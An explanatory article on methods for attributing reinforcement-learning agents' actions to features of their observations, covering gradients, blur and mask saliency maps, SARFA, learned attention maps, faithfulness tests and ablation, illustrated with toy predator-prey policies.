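# Attributing a reinforcement-learning agent's actions to features of its observations

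## What it means to attribute an action to an observation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. Such agents play board games and video games, drive simulated cars, and steer swarms of robots. Most use a neural network to pick actions, and nobody can tell why an agent chose a particular action just by reading the network's many thousands of internal numbers. Attribution methods attempt a partial explanation by scoring how much each part of the agent's observation contributed to its action.

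Attributing an action to part of an observation requires specifying what that part contributed to and what it is being compared with. Two methods can give the same part quite different scores without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents often doesn't define what is being explained, which makes it hard to compare the results of different methods.

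### The loop

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, where they trained groups of simulated prey and predators together in a flat world. At each time step, a prey receives an observation, a list of numbers giving its own position, velocity and orientation, and the relative positions and orientations of the six nearest predators and six nearest prey. Its action is two numbers, a rate of turn and a forward acceleration. The simulator then moves all the animals, calculates the rewards and produces the next observation. A prey loses 1 point when a predator touches it and a small amount for turning and accelerating. In the walled version of the world, it also loses 0.1 points for touching a wall.

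The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each available action. Some policies also use earlier observations. The observation usually leaves out part of the state of the world. For example, a seventh predator would not appear in the prey's list. A feature is any part of the observation that one can vary by itself, such as a single number, a patch of pixels or an object.

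Rewards add up to a return. Counting from time t,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a capture on the third step from now contributes −0.81. The value function is the return to expect on average, either from a state, V(s), or after a particular action in that state, Q(s, a). Many agents learn an estimate of V alongside the policy. Others learn only Q, and their policy consists of taking whichever action has the highest estimate.

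Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same action probabilities. Attribution depends on this, because an experimenter can run the policy again with one part of the input changed and know that any difference in the probabilities comes from that change.

### Action, return and predicted value

An attribution can concern the action the policy chose, the return the agent later collected, or the value that the agent or an outside observer predicted. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish these using the example of a car that navigates by road signs. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance. Suppose the car follows the arrow, ignores the distance, and picks a direction at random if it cannot see the arrow. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10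 for arriving. The first sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, but both roads from that junction reach the destination in the same number of turns.

At the first junction, the arrow affects the car's action, because covering it lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5. It doesn't affect the return, which is 10 − 2 = 8 by either road. The distance affects neither. However, the distance can help an onlooker predict the return, even though the car never uses it. If the onlooker knows only that the car is at one of the two junctions on its route, the best guess is 8.5, because the return is 8 from the first and 9 from the second. After reading "10 miles", the onlooker can tell that the car is at the first junction and revises the guess to 8. At the second junction, the arrow does affect the return, because a wrong turn there takes the car off the map for a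 return of −1. Guessing which way to turn would give an average return of 4, compared with the 9 the car gets by following the arrow.

Attributions of return and of predicted value differ most in a case where the agent must defend. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent and has to block the opponent from completing a line. An attribution of the return gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks, since an agent that could not see them might well fail to block, and lose. An attribution of the predicted value gives every square zero, because all the positions this agent meets end in a draw, so the value is always 0 and there is no variation to attribute. Someone who studied only this agent's value function would conclude that the threat was irrelevant, even though the agent was blocking it.

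Attributing the return also takes more work. The action probabilities and the value estimate require only a query to the network, whereas a return depends on what happens next. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, pin it down as follows: the agent acts on partial information whenever it is in the one state under study, acts on full information everywhere else, and the difference in expected return is what the missing features were worth. (Both works then split the credit between features with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which features could be added.)

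All of this depends on an assumption about what the car does when part of the sign is missing. Beechey and colleagues also describe a second car that turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles. The two cars behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but the arrow gets all the credit for the first car's turn, while the arrow and the distance share the credit equally for the second car's. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue more generally that it is meaningless to ask how far an input is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should have been instead. The question must also specify an alternative output. Rachum and colleagues use the example of a barn fire, where "because it had oxygen in it" is true but explains nothing, since the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and did not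 burn. "Why did the prey flee?" is short for "why did it flee rather than stay?", and sometimes for "why did it flee left rather than right?", which may have a different answer.

### Where to intervene

To find out what contributed to an action, an experimenter changes something and checks whether the action changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the causal chain for an agent that plays video games, from the state of the game, through the pixels on the screen, to the network and its action. An experimenter can change the pixels, the game state, or the training that produced the network.

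Editing the network's input changes the numbers or pixels that the policy receives without changing the world, and so shows what this policy's output depends on. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real property from the corresponding number given to the algorithm. The numbers cause the output regardless of how the real properties affect one another, so the experimenter can run the test without a theory of predators. However, the edited input may be one that no world would produce. Atrey and colleagues note that pixel edits are inconsistent with the process that draws the screen, and that the network's function may not be well defined on the resulting images. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the agent met in training.

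A state intervention changes the simulated world, and the simulator then produces the observation as usual. This tests what the agent would do if the situation were different. The observation stays realistic, but several features may change at once. For example, deleting the predator also stops the neighbours from running. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it changes more than the experimenter intended.

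The last option is to retrain without the feature, which tests whether training could have produced the behaviour without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups retraining with replacing a feature by a neutral value or averaging over its possible values. This grouping is useful mathematically, but it hides a large difference when explaining one particular policy, because retraining discards that policy and builds another. Beechey and colleagues observe that the new policy solves a different optimisation problem and may not act as the old one would with the feature unknown.

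Mi and colleagues used all three methods on their prey. In the walled world, they could not easily tell whether the prey turned because of the predator or the wall, so they fixed the predator's relative position in the input at (0, 0). The prey still avoided the walls, circling steadily inside them. In the open world, they held the predators still, released them, and froze them again to see how the prey responded to a stable scene and to a changing one. They also retrained prey without some of the features. Prey trained without their neighbours' orientations still aligned with each other, but those trained without relative positions did not coordinate their movement.

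Two of these results are weaker than they look. Zeros also fill the empty slots in a prey's observation when few neighbours are in view, so the network may have treated (0, 0) as a predator on top of the prey or as something close to no predator. The retraining result shows that prey can learn to align without seeing orientations. Mi and colleagues take it to confirm that position, not orientation, is the critical feature for coordination, but only a test on the original prey would show whether they used orientations.

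### Why fleeing and defending are hard cases

Signs of threat usually occur together. When a predator is close, the neighbours are usually running too, so a policy that responds to one of these signs will look much like a policy that responds to another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a well-known example from a platform game. In the training levels, the coin that the agent had to reach was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

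This can happen even when the cues do not coincide perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training levels in which the intended goal and a stand-in for it call for different behaviour. Suppose returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and training may fall short of the best possible return by up to ε. They prove that if such levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere still counts as successfully trained. The theorem is about goals, and whether attributions can reveal goals is a separate question, but the same arithmetic applies to cues. When two cues rarely disagree, a policy that follows the wrong one loses little reward, so training does little to correct it.

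Dangerous states are also rare for a competent agent. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how the states that a learned policy avoids shrink to a vanishing share of its training data, until the network forgets what it had learned about them and enters them again. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) finds the same scarcity in driving, medical diagnosis and aerospace. The policy has thus practised least in the situations we most want explained, and these also offer the fewest real examples from which to draw a plausible replacement for a feature. An attribution score averaged over ordinary experience will mostly describe how the agent acts when it is not in danger.

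Researchers also describe agents in psychological terms. Mi and colleagues call a reward of −1 for being caught "grounded in survival instincts". The "fear model" of Lipton and colleagues is a classifier that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and training subtracts a multiple of that probability from the agent's value target. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) compares its agent's learned avoidance to fear conditioning in animals, and uses the language of anxiety disorders to describe the effects of shifting a threshold. These words are harmless as names for components or as sources of design ideas, but they mislead when they replace a test. Someone who says "It fled because it was afraid of the predator" is assuming that the predator was the feature that mattered, which is what an attribution should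 find out. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the influential parts of an image, and found further experimental evidence for three. One of the claims was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it, and it is unclear what observation could show that to be false.

### Two toy prey

In a small example, a prey observes two features, each 0 or 1: x1 is 1 when a predator is near, and x2 is 1 when a neighbour is fleeing. The prey flees with probability σ(10(x1 + x2) − 5), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Either signal alone almost always makes it flee. A second prey uses only x1 and flees with probability σ(10x1 − 5). In training, x1 and x2 are always equal, and both are 1 in one state out of five.

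| x1 (predator near) | x2 (neighbour fleeing) | Share of training states | First prey flees | Second prey flees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.9999997 | 0.9933 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.9933 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |

In calm states the two are identical. Under threat the first prey practically always flees, and the second fails to about once in 150 times. Over the whole of training the first flees in 20.5% of steps and the second in 20.4%. Somebody watching the second prey would wait about 750 steps on average to see it stand still in front of a predator, and would probably put that down to noise. Yet the two policies differ completely in what they depend on, as the last row of the table shows: when a neighbour flees and no predator is near, one prey almost certainly runs and the other almost certainly stays. (Janzing and colleagues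 use a close relative of the second prey, a function that returns x1 and ignores an x2 that always equals it, to show how an attribution method can give credit to an input the function never uses.)

When both signals are on, setting x1 to 0 in the input and leaving x2 at 1 stops the second prey from fleeing but not the first. Removing the predator from the world also stops the neighbour, if the neighbour was fleeing from that predator, so x1 and x2 both fall to 0 and neither prey flees. If either prey is retrained without x1, it can still learn to flee on cue, because x2 serves just as well as a signal. Only the edit to the input distinguishes the two prey, and it does so with an observation that neither has ever received. A formula gives a definite output for that observation, but training never constrained a neural network's output there, so it is much less clear how informative the network's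 output is.

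## Saliency maps: scoring each part of the input

Saliency maps apply the test used to distinguish the two toy prey to every part of an observation. For each pixel, object or board square, the researcher estimates how much one of the policy's outputs depends on that part, and usually draws the scores over the image as a heat map. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the input and which output they measure. Either choice can change the map completely, even for the same agent and observation.

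### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Neural networks are differentiable, so for any output f, one backward pass gives ∂f/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ. This is the rate at which f would change if that pixel changed slightly.

The researcher still has to choose f. A policy network typically computes one unbounded number for each action, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions. The toy prey that flees at either signal has a logit for fleeing of z = 10(x1 + x2) − 5, so the gradient of the logit with respect to the predator signal x1 is 10. Its probability of fleeing is p = σ(z), which has the gradient 10p(1 − p). When both signals are on, p is 0.9999997 and this gradient is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A map of the probability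 would therefore barely show the predator signal, even though it stands out on a map of the logit.

Both maps are correct. The gradient of the probability is small because the prey is so certain to flee that a slightly fainter predator would make no difference. But this is awkward for anyone studying escape, because a well-trained agent will often be most certain of its action, and the gradient therefore smallest, when the danger is most obvious.

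Some variants average the gradient over several inputs. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one that averages over noisy copies of the observation. Another, called integrated gradients, averages along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. The table gives the predator signal's score under several methods, for the prey that responds to either signal and the prey that responds only to the predator. Both signals are on, and the baseline is (0, 0).

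| Score of the predator signal | Either-signal prey | Predator-only prey |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability | 0.000003 | 0.066 |
| Gradient of the logit | 10 | 10 |
| Integrated gradient of the probability | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Drop in probability when x1 is set to 0 | 0.0067 | 0.987 |
| Drop in logit when x1 is set to 0 | 10 | 10 |

The logit scores are the same for both prey, although setting x1 to 0 would stop only one of them from fleeing. The drop in probability separates them clearly, but it would also suggest that the predator hardly matters to the either-signal prey, which is true only as long as the neighbour keeps running. (All five methods give the neighbour signal a score of exactly zero for the prey that ignores it, so any of them would reveal that difference.)

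Chen and colleagues compared attribution methods by trying to reconstruct an agent's actions from its attributions. For each feature within a chosen distance of the agent, they found the action it contributed to most. They then took the most common of these actions as their prediction and counted how often it matched the agent's actual action. Attributions computed after the softmax consistently gave better predictions than those computed before it, and replacing features one at a time usually worked better than using gradients. The best combination of method and distance matched the agent's action only 34% to 46% of the time in games with image inputs, compared with 66% in a version of Pac-Man whose input was a grid of object locations.

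### Blurring and masking

Gradients have another weakness. The small change that most affects a network's output is often a speckle of pixel values that no game would ever draw. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to read for this reason, and tried a change with a visual meaning instead. They blurred one small region of the frame at a time:

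I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 over several pixels, so the result is blurred around that point and normal elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is there, its pixels spread out and the agent becomes less certain where it is. Greydanus and colleagues then ran the network on the original observation s and the altered one s′, and scored the region twice:

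S_π = ½‖π(s) − π(s′)‖² for the policy, and S_V = ½(V(s) − V(s′))² for the value estimate.

They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map of an 80 × 80 frame requires 256 altered copies of the frame.

In practice they used logits instead of the probabilities π because the maps came out sharper. Sharper maps are easier to look at, but using logits makes the scores less accurate. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if a blur raised all the logits of a six-action agent by 1, the blurred region would score 3 even though the policy had not changed.

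Blurring also cannot show that an empty region matters, since blurring a patch of plain background changes nothing. When an agent is escaping through a gap, the gap may be the most important thing on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues also blurred only the latest frame, while their agents had a memory of earlier ones. In one Pong map, the ball was approaching the agent's paddle yet scored almost nothing. The researchers explained that the ball moves predictably, so the agent has little need to observe it in every frame. If so, the low score means that the agent could do without this view of the ball, but the ball may still have affected the action through the agent's memory.

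Rahul Iyer and colleagues (2018) masked whole objects instead of patches. Their method finds the objects in the frame, covers each with a constant gray, and scores it by the change in the value of the chosen action â. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) write this change as Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â) in *Explain Your Move*. Objects are easier to interpret than patches, and this score measures the change for one action, whereas S_π adds up changes over all actions.

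However, it can be badly misleading when the feature is a threat. Suppose that a prey's estimated values are −0.2 for fleeing and −0.9 for staying when a predator is near, and −0.05 and 0 when it is absent. The prey flees only because of the predator, but the predator's score for fleeing is −0.2 − (−0.05) = −0.15, which looks like evidence against fleeing. The predator makes both actions worse and causes flight by making staying worse than fleeing, a comparison that a score based on only one action's value misses.

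### Scoring the chosen action against the others

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to address this sort of problem. In one of their chess examples, White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so both the blur scores and Iyer's score mark that queen as important, although it has nothing to do with the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the chosen move, and the earlier methods highlight that pawn too.

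To deal with the queen, SARFA first converts the Q-values to relative ones with a softmax, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. It then takes the drop for the chosen action:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp is zero. To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest, giving a distribution R over the other actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far removing the feature shifts this distribution:

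D = Σ R(s′, a) ln[R(s′, a) / R(s, a)], summed over all a other than â

D is 0 if the other actions keep their relative standing and has no upper limit. SARFA turns it into K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as D grows, and then takes the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its parts is low. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the chosen action's relative standing by Δp = 0.4. If the other actions barely shift, with D = 0.25, then K = 0.8 and the score is 0.64/1.2 = 0.53. If they shift a lot, with D = 4, then K = 0.2 and the score is 0.16/0.6 = 0.27, half as high for the same Δp.

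Whether it should earn half the credit depends on the question. For example, a prey might have three actions, with Q-values of 4 for fleeing left, 3 for fleeing right and 0 for staying. A predator is close, and a wall to the right makes that side slightly worse, so the prey flees left.

| Feature removed | New Q-values (left, right, stay) | Δp | D | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 0, 0, 3 | 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
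| Wall | 4, 4, 0 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Removing the predator lowers the standing of the chosen action three times as much as removing the wall, yet the two get nearly equal scores. The predator's score is reduced because its presence also made fleeing right better than staying, which counts as an effect on other actions. That may be reasonable when explaining why the prey fled left rather than right, but it badly understates the predator's role in why the prey fled at all. Merging the two directions into a single "flee" action before scoring would fix this, since only one other action would remain and D would always be zero.

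The softmax is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied all the rewards by ten, an agent that always picks the highest Q-value could behave as before, but P, Δp and D would change. Puri and colleagues also note that SARFA removes features one at a time, ignoring correlations between them, and that it cannot score an empty square.

### Helping people solve puzzles

Puri and colleagues showed fifteen chess puzzles to forty players of moderate strength, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

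| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA helped, and the other two maps left people worse off than no map at all. (Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were marginally better than nothing, which their own figures contradict.)

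This is good evidence that SARFA's maps are useful hints, but not that they are faithful, meaning that they match what the agent's output depends on. A puzzle has one correct move, and any picture that highlights the pieces involved in that move will help people find it. A chess teacher could draw such a picture without knowing anything about the agent. The agent here was the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through future positions and rates them with hand-built rules. Its evaluation changes when White's queen is removed, so a map that highlights the queen can be faithful to that evaluation even if it is a poor hint.

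The same goes for a second test, in which three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles and SARFA's maps matched their markings best. If an agent found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would differ from the experts' markings and score lower on this test.

### Maps that a network learns to draw

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) builds the map into the agent, whereas all the methods so far probe a finished agent from outside. An attention module sits between the layers that process the image and the layers that choose the action. It assigns a weight to each location in the processed image and is trained with the rest of the agent. The map highlights the part of the screen that each location covers, in proportion to its weight. Agents with the module scored about as well as those without it, for instance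 624 points against 618 in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. A second design produced sharper maps, but agents using it played worse.

Attention weights have the advantage of being part of the computation, but a high weight only lets information through to later layers, which may not use it. Chen and colleagues found that attention weights reconstructed one Pac-Man agent's actions 31% of the time, compared with 39% for replacing features one by one. Attention also can't explain an existing agent that lacks an attention module, because adding one means training a new policy.

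Nikulin and colleagues evaluated their maps by comparing them with the eye movements of people playing the same games. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) object in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that human gaze is only a surrogate for the machine's computation. An agent that relies on an odd cue should have a map that looks nothing like a person's gaze, which is the same problem as with the chess experts.

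In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, which trains a second network to draw maps for an agent that stays fixed. For each available action, this network produces a mask m with values between 0 and 1. The mask keeps some pixels and replaces the others with a reference value r, giving the image s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m). Zuo and colleagues feed this image to the agent and train the mask network towards three goals:

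- The mask for the chosen action should lead the agent to choose that action, and the masks for other actions should not.
- The pixels left out of a mask should leave the agent undecided, with equal probabilities for all actions.
- The mask should cover only a small part of the image.

In Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its original choice on 95.9% of images filtered through VisionMask's maps, compared with 16.9% for both SARFA's and the blur method's. The comparison favours VisionMask, since its training rewards exactly this outcome. The older methods' maps were never meant as filters, and a map of faint scores turns most of the picture into background. VisionMask's training also rewards any mask that brings about the chosen action, including one that cuts the picture into an odd shape that happens to trigger that action. Such a mask would pass the test without showing what the agent relied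 on in the full image.

Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agents' decisions, and over 89% answered yes, though people can feel that a map helps them even when it is wrong.

### An agent with planted hints

Checking a saliency map properly requires an agent whose reasons are already known. Greydanus and colleagues tried to create such agents by training them to imitate a strong expert agent. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and lit one pixel to indicate the expert's most likely action, so an agent could succeed just by reading the hints. They trained a control group the same way but set the hint pixels at random, so those agents had to look at the game itself.

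All the agents reached or beat human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps revealed the difference in all three games tested, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and differing clearly from the control group's maps.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Without maps, 15 students thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control agent. With maps, 8 chose the hint-reading agent and 18 chose the control agent, while 5 could not tell either time. About two thirds identified the hint pixels as the hint-reading agent's main source of information once they had the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but many students wrote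 that they had changed their minds because of the "green dots".

This experiment, unlike the chess study, has an approximately known answer, and the maps matched it. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, and had inserted the feature themselves. The case is also easy, because the hints sat in a fixed place away from the action, and the experiment compared an agent that had every reason to use them with one that had none. A predator and a fleeing neighbour are much harder to separate, because they move, overlap and appear together. The training also only made it likely that the agents relied on the hints. Seeing a trained agent's play collapse when the hints were scrambled would have confirmed it.

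Saliency maps can suggest hypotheses even when nobody knows why an agent acts as it does. In Ms. Pac-Man, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak agents' maps didn't highlight the ghosts. This led them to examine the rewards, and they found that an agent received no direct penalty when a ghost caught it. Anyone can confirm that without a map, but most interpretations of maps are never checked independently. Atrey and colleagues tested some by altering the games and concluded that maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

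Maier and colleagues are developing another way to check attribution methods against known answers. They rebuilt the Atari game console as a program that gradients can pass through, so researchers can compare a method's output with a mechanism whose every step is recorded. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. The approach may eventually expose bad attribution methods, but it would not reveal the mechanism inside a trained agent, only the console's.

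### Randomising the weights

Researchers have also devised checks that work without a known correct answer. One is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map reflects what the agent learned, this should change it a great deal. A map that stays the same must come from the image alone, much as an edge detector would outline the same objects for any agent.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied this check to agents playing four games. They randomised each network layer by layer, starting from the output, and after each step compared the new maps with the originals on 1,000 game states. The blur method was less sensitive to the output layer than a similar method that covers patches with a plain colour. This is worrying because the output layer turns the network's internal summary of the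 screen into a preference among actions.

A likely reason is that the blur method adds up changes over all the actions. Let h be the network's summary and W the output weights, so the outputs are Wh. Blurring a region changes h by Δh, and the score is ½‖WΔh‖². If W is random, the score is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖², whatever the random weights are. The map then shows which regions change h most, but little about which action they favour. Huber and colleagues built two variants to find the cause, one that blacks out regions instead of blurring them and one that scores only the chosen action.

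A map that passes the check depends on the weights but can still be wrong, so Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that don't work at all.

### Deletion and insertion

Researchers can test whether the highlighted pixels matter by removing pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plotting the probability of the original action as they disappear. In this deletion test, if the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled image and restores the pixels in the same order, and here a good map gives a large area.

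Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on their four agents, restoring about 1.2% of the image at each step. They left out deletion tests because these too closely resemble the way the maps are made, and so would favor methods that score pixels by removing them.

They also had to decide what to measure, because their agents output Q-values, which combine how good the situation is with how good the action is. A pixel that shows the agent is about to die may lower every Q-value without favouring any action. So they ran one set of tests on the Q-value and another on the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the situation's general value. For an agent in danger, attributing the Q-value can show what signals the danger, while attributing the advantage can show what determines the escape. The methods performed quite differently on the two measures.

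The value used to fill hidden pixels also affects the scores. Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask for Super Mario Bros with several reference values. The game's background colour gave the best insertion score, 67.5 compared with 51.7 for black, but black gave the better deletion score, 16.8 compared with 20.4, where lower is better. Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. On the same game, RISE, which uses random masks, scored slightly better than VisionMask on deletion (18.9 compared with 20.4) and much worse on insertion (38.0 compared with 67.6). In the driving game Enduro, VisionMask's maps preserved the agent's choice 98.7% of the time and the blur maps 27.4%, yet their deletion scores were almost the same, 32.9 and 34.6.

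These disagreements are more than noise. Suppose both signals are on for the toy prey that responds to either one, and we explain its action as "it fled because a predator was near." If we keep the predator signal and remove the neighbour, the prey still flees, so the explanation looks excellent. If we remove the predator signal and keep the neighbour, the prey also flees, so the explanation looks worthless. The first test checks whether the predator signal is enough to make the prey flee, and the second checks whether it is necessary.

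Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts can arise between any of three criteria. Infidelity measures how far the scores are from the actual changes in output when features change. Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those features are removed. They construct a model with four features and an output of 20 and compare three explanations of it, using each explanation's top two features to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

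| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The one with zero infidelity gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but it scores worst on the other two criteria because the features interact.

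Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores alone doesn't make one. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, but the argument also applies to agents. No method can be called the most faithful until someone chooses which question it should answer. An engineer who wants to know which cue to remove so that a robot stops fleeing needs comprehensiveness, while one who wants to know which cue alone would make it flee needs sufficiency.

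### Following maps through training

Most studies of saliency maps examine a few frames from a trained agent, which makes it easy to pick frames that support a preferred explanation. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead tracked the maps throughout training. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of frames and repeatedly added up the scores for each object as the agents learned. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the network.

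In Breakout, they compared four training algorithms, with ten agents each. At first, all the agents developed alike, with saliency shifting from the bricks to the ball and paddle before their play noticeably improved. Later, the agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, ended with about 60% of the total saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN earned roughly as many points as A2C and PPO, so its reliance on the bricks was not apparent from its game score.

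Beylier and colleagues then tested this by recolouring the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in the maps also appeared under three other saliency methods. The recolouring test is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the maps correctly predicted which agents would fail and the test could have shown otherwise.

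They ran a similar test in a version of Pong with two balls. When only one ball carried a reward, the agents' maps still gave some weight to the other. In trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, it usually went for the ball with the higher score on its map, but sometimes chased the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

Chen and colleagues used their reconstruction method to follow a Pac-Man agent through training. While the agent still lost every game, the ghosts' attributions already predicted its moves about as well as they predicted a trained agent's, but its response to food was less developed. They infer that the agent learned to survive before it learned to win.

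Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can hide relations such as distances and velocities. This makes adding up scores by object less useful for studying avoidance. Whether a prey should run depends more on how far away the predator is and how fast it is approaching than on whether it is in view, and the total score for the predator's pixels cannot separate these factors.

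## Removing a feature and watching the behaviour

Recolouring the bricks in Breakout was persuasive because the agents had to keep playing with the altered screen. Ablation generalises this approach by removing a feature's information and observing what the policy does without it. Blur and mask methods already do this for one patch of one frame. An ablation usually removes a named feature, such as the predator or an opponent's paddle, and can keep it missing for a whole episode.

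### Changed actions and lost return

The experimenter picks a feature and a replacement value, puts the replacement into each observation before the policy receives it, and compares the result with the untouched policy. One way to compare them is on a fixed set of recorded observations. If s′ is the altered version of observation s, the change in the policy is

D(s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π(a|s′)|, summed over all actions a

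This measure is 0 if the action probabilities stay the same, and 1 if the policy now takes only actions it would never have taken before. The other way is to let both versions play whole episodes and subtract one average return from the other.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a mask changes a prey's action in one state out of 100, and any such change gets it caught. The average of D is 0.01, but the chance of surviving 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Conversely, a mask might make a prey alone in an open field turn left instead of right in half of all states without doing it any harm.

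Early errors also lead to new states. The recorded observations come from the intact policy's own play, so they won't include many in which the prey is cornered. A masked prey may soon get itself cornered, and then act badly for lack of practice, even if the missing feature has no bearing on how to get out. The loss of return includes all of this. It shows whether the dependence matters in the long run, while D is the better guide to why the agent took a particular action. (Beechey and Şimşek's definition is a compromise: it withholds the features in one state only, then measures the return.)

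### When one cue covers for another

Removing features one at a time can miss a dependence altogether. The table shows the toy prey again, with both signals on. Removing a signal means setting it to 0. The table also includes a third prey that flees only if it receives both signals, with probability σ(10(x1 + x2) − 15).

| Signal removed | Either-signal prey flees | Predator-only prey flees | Both-signals prey flees |
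|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9999997 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 |
| Predator (x1) | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Neighbour (x2) | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| Both | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |

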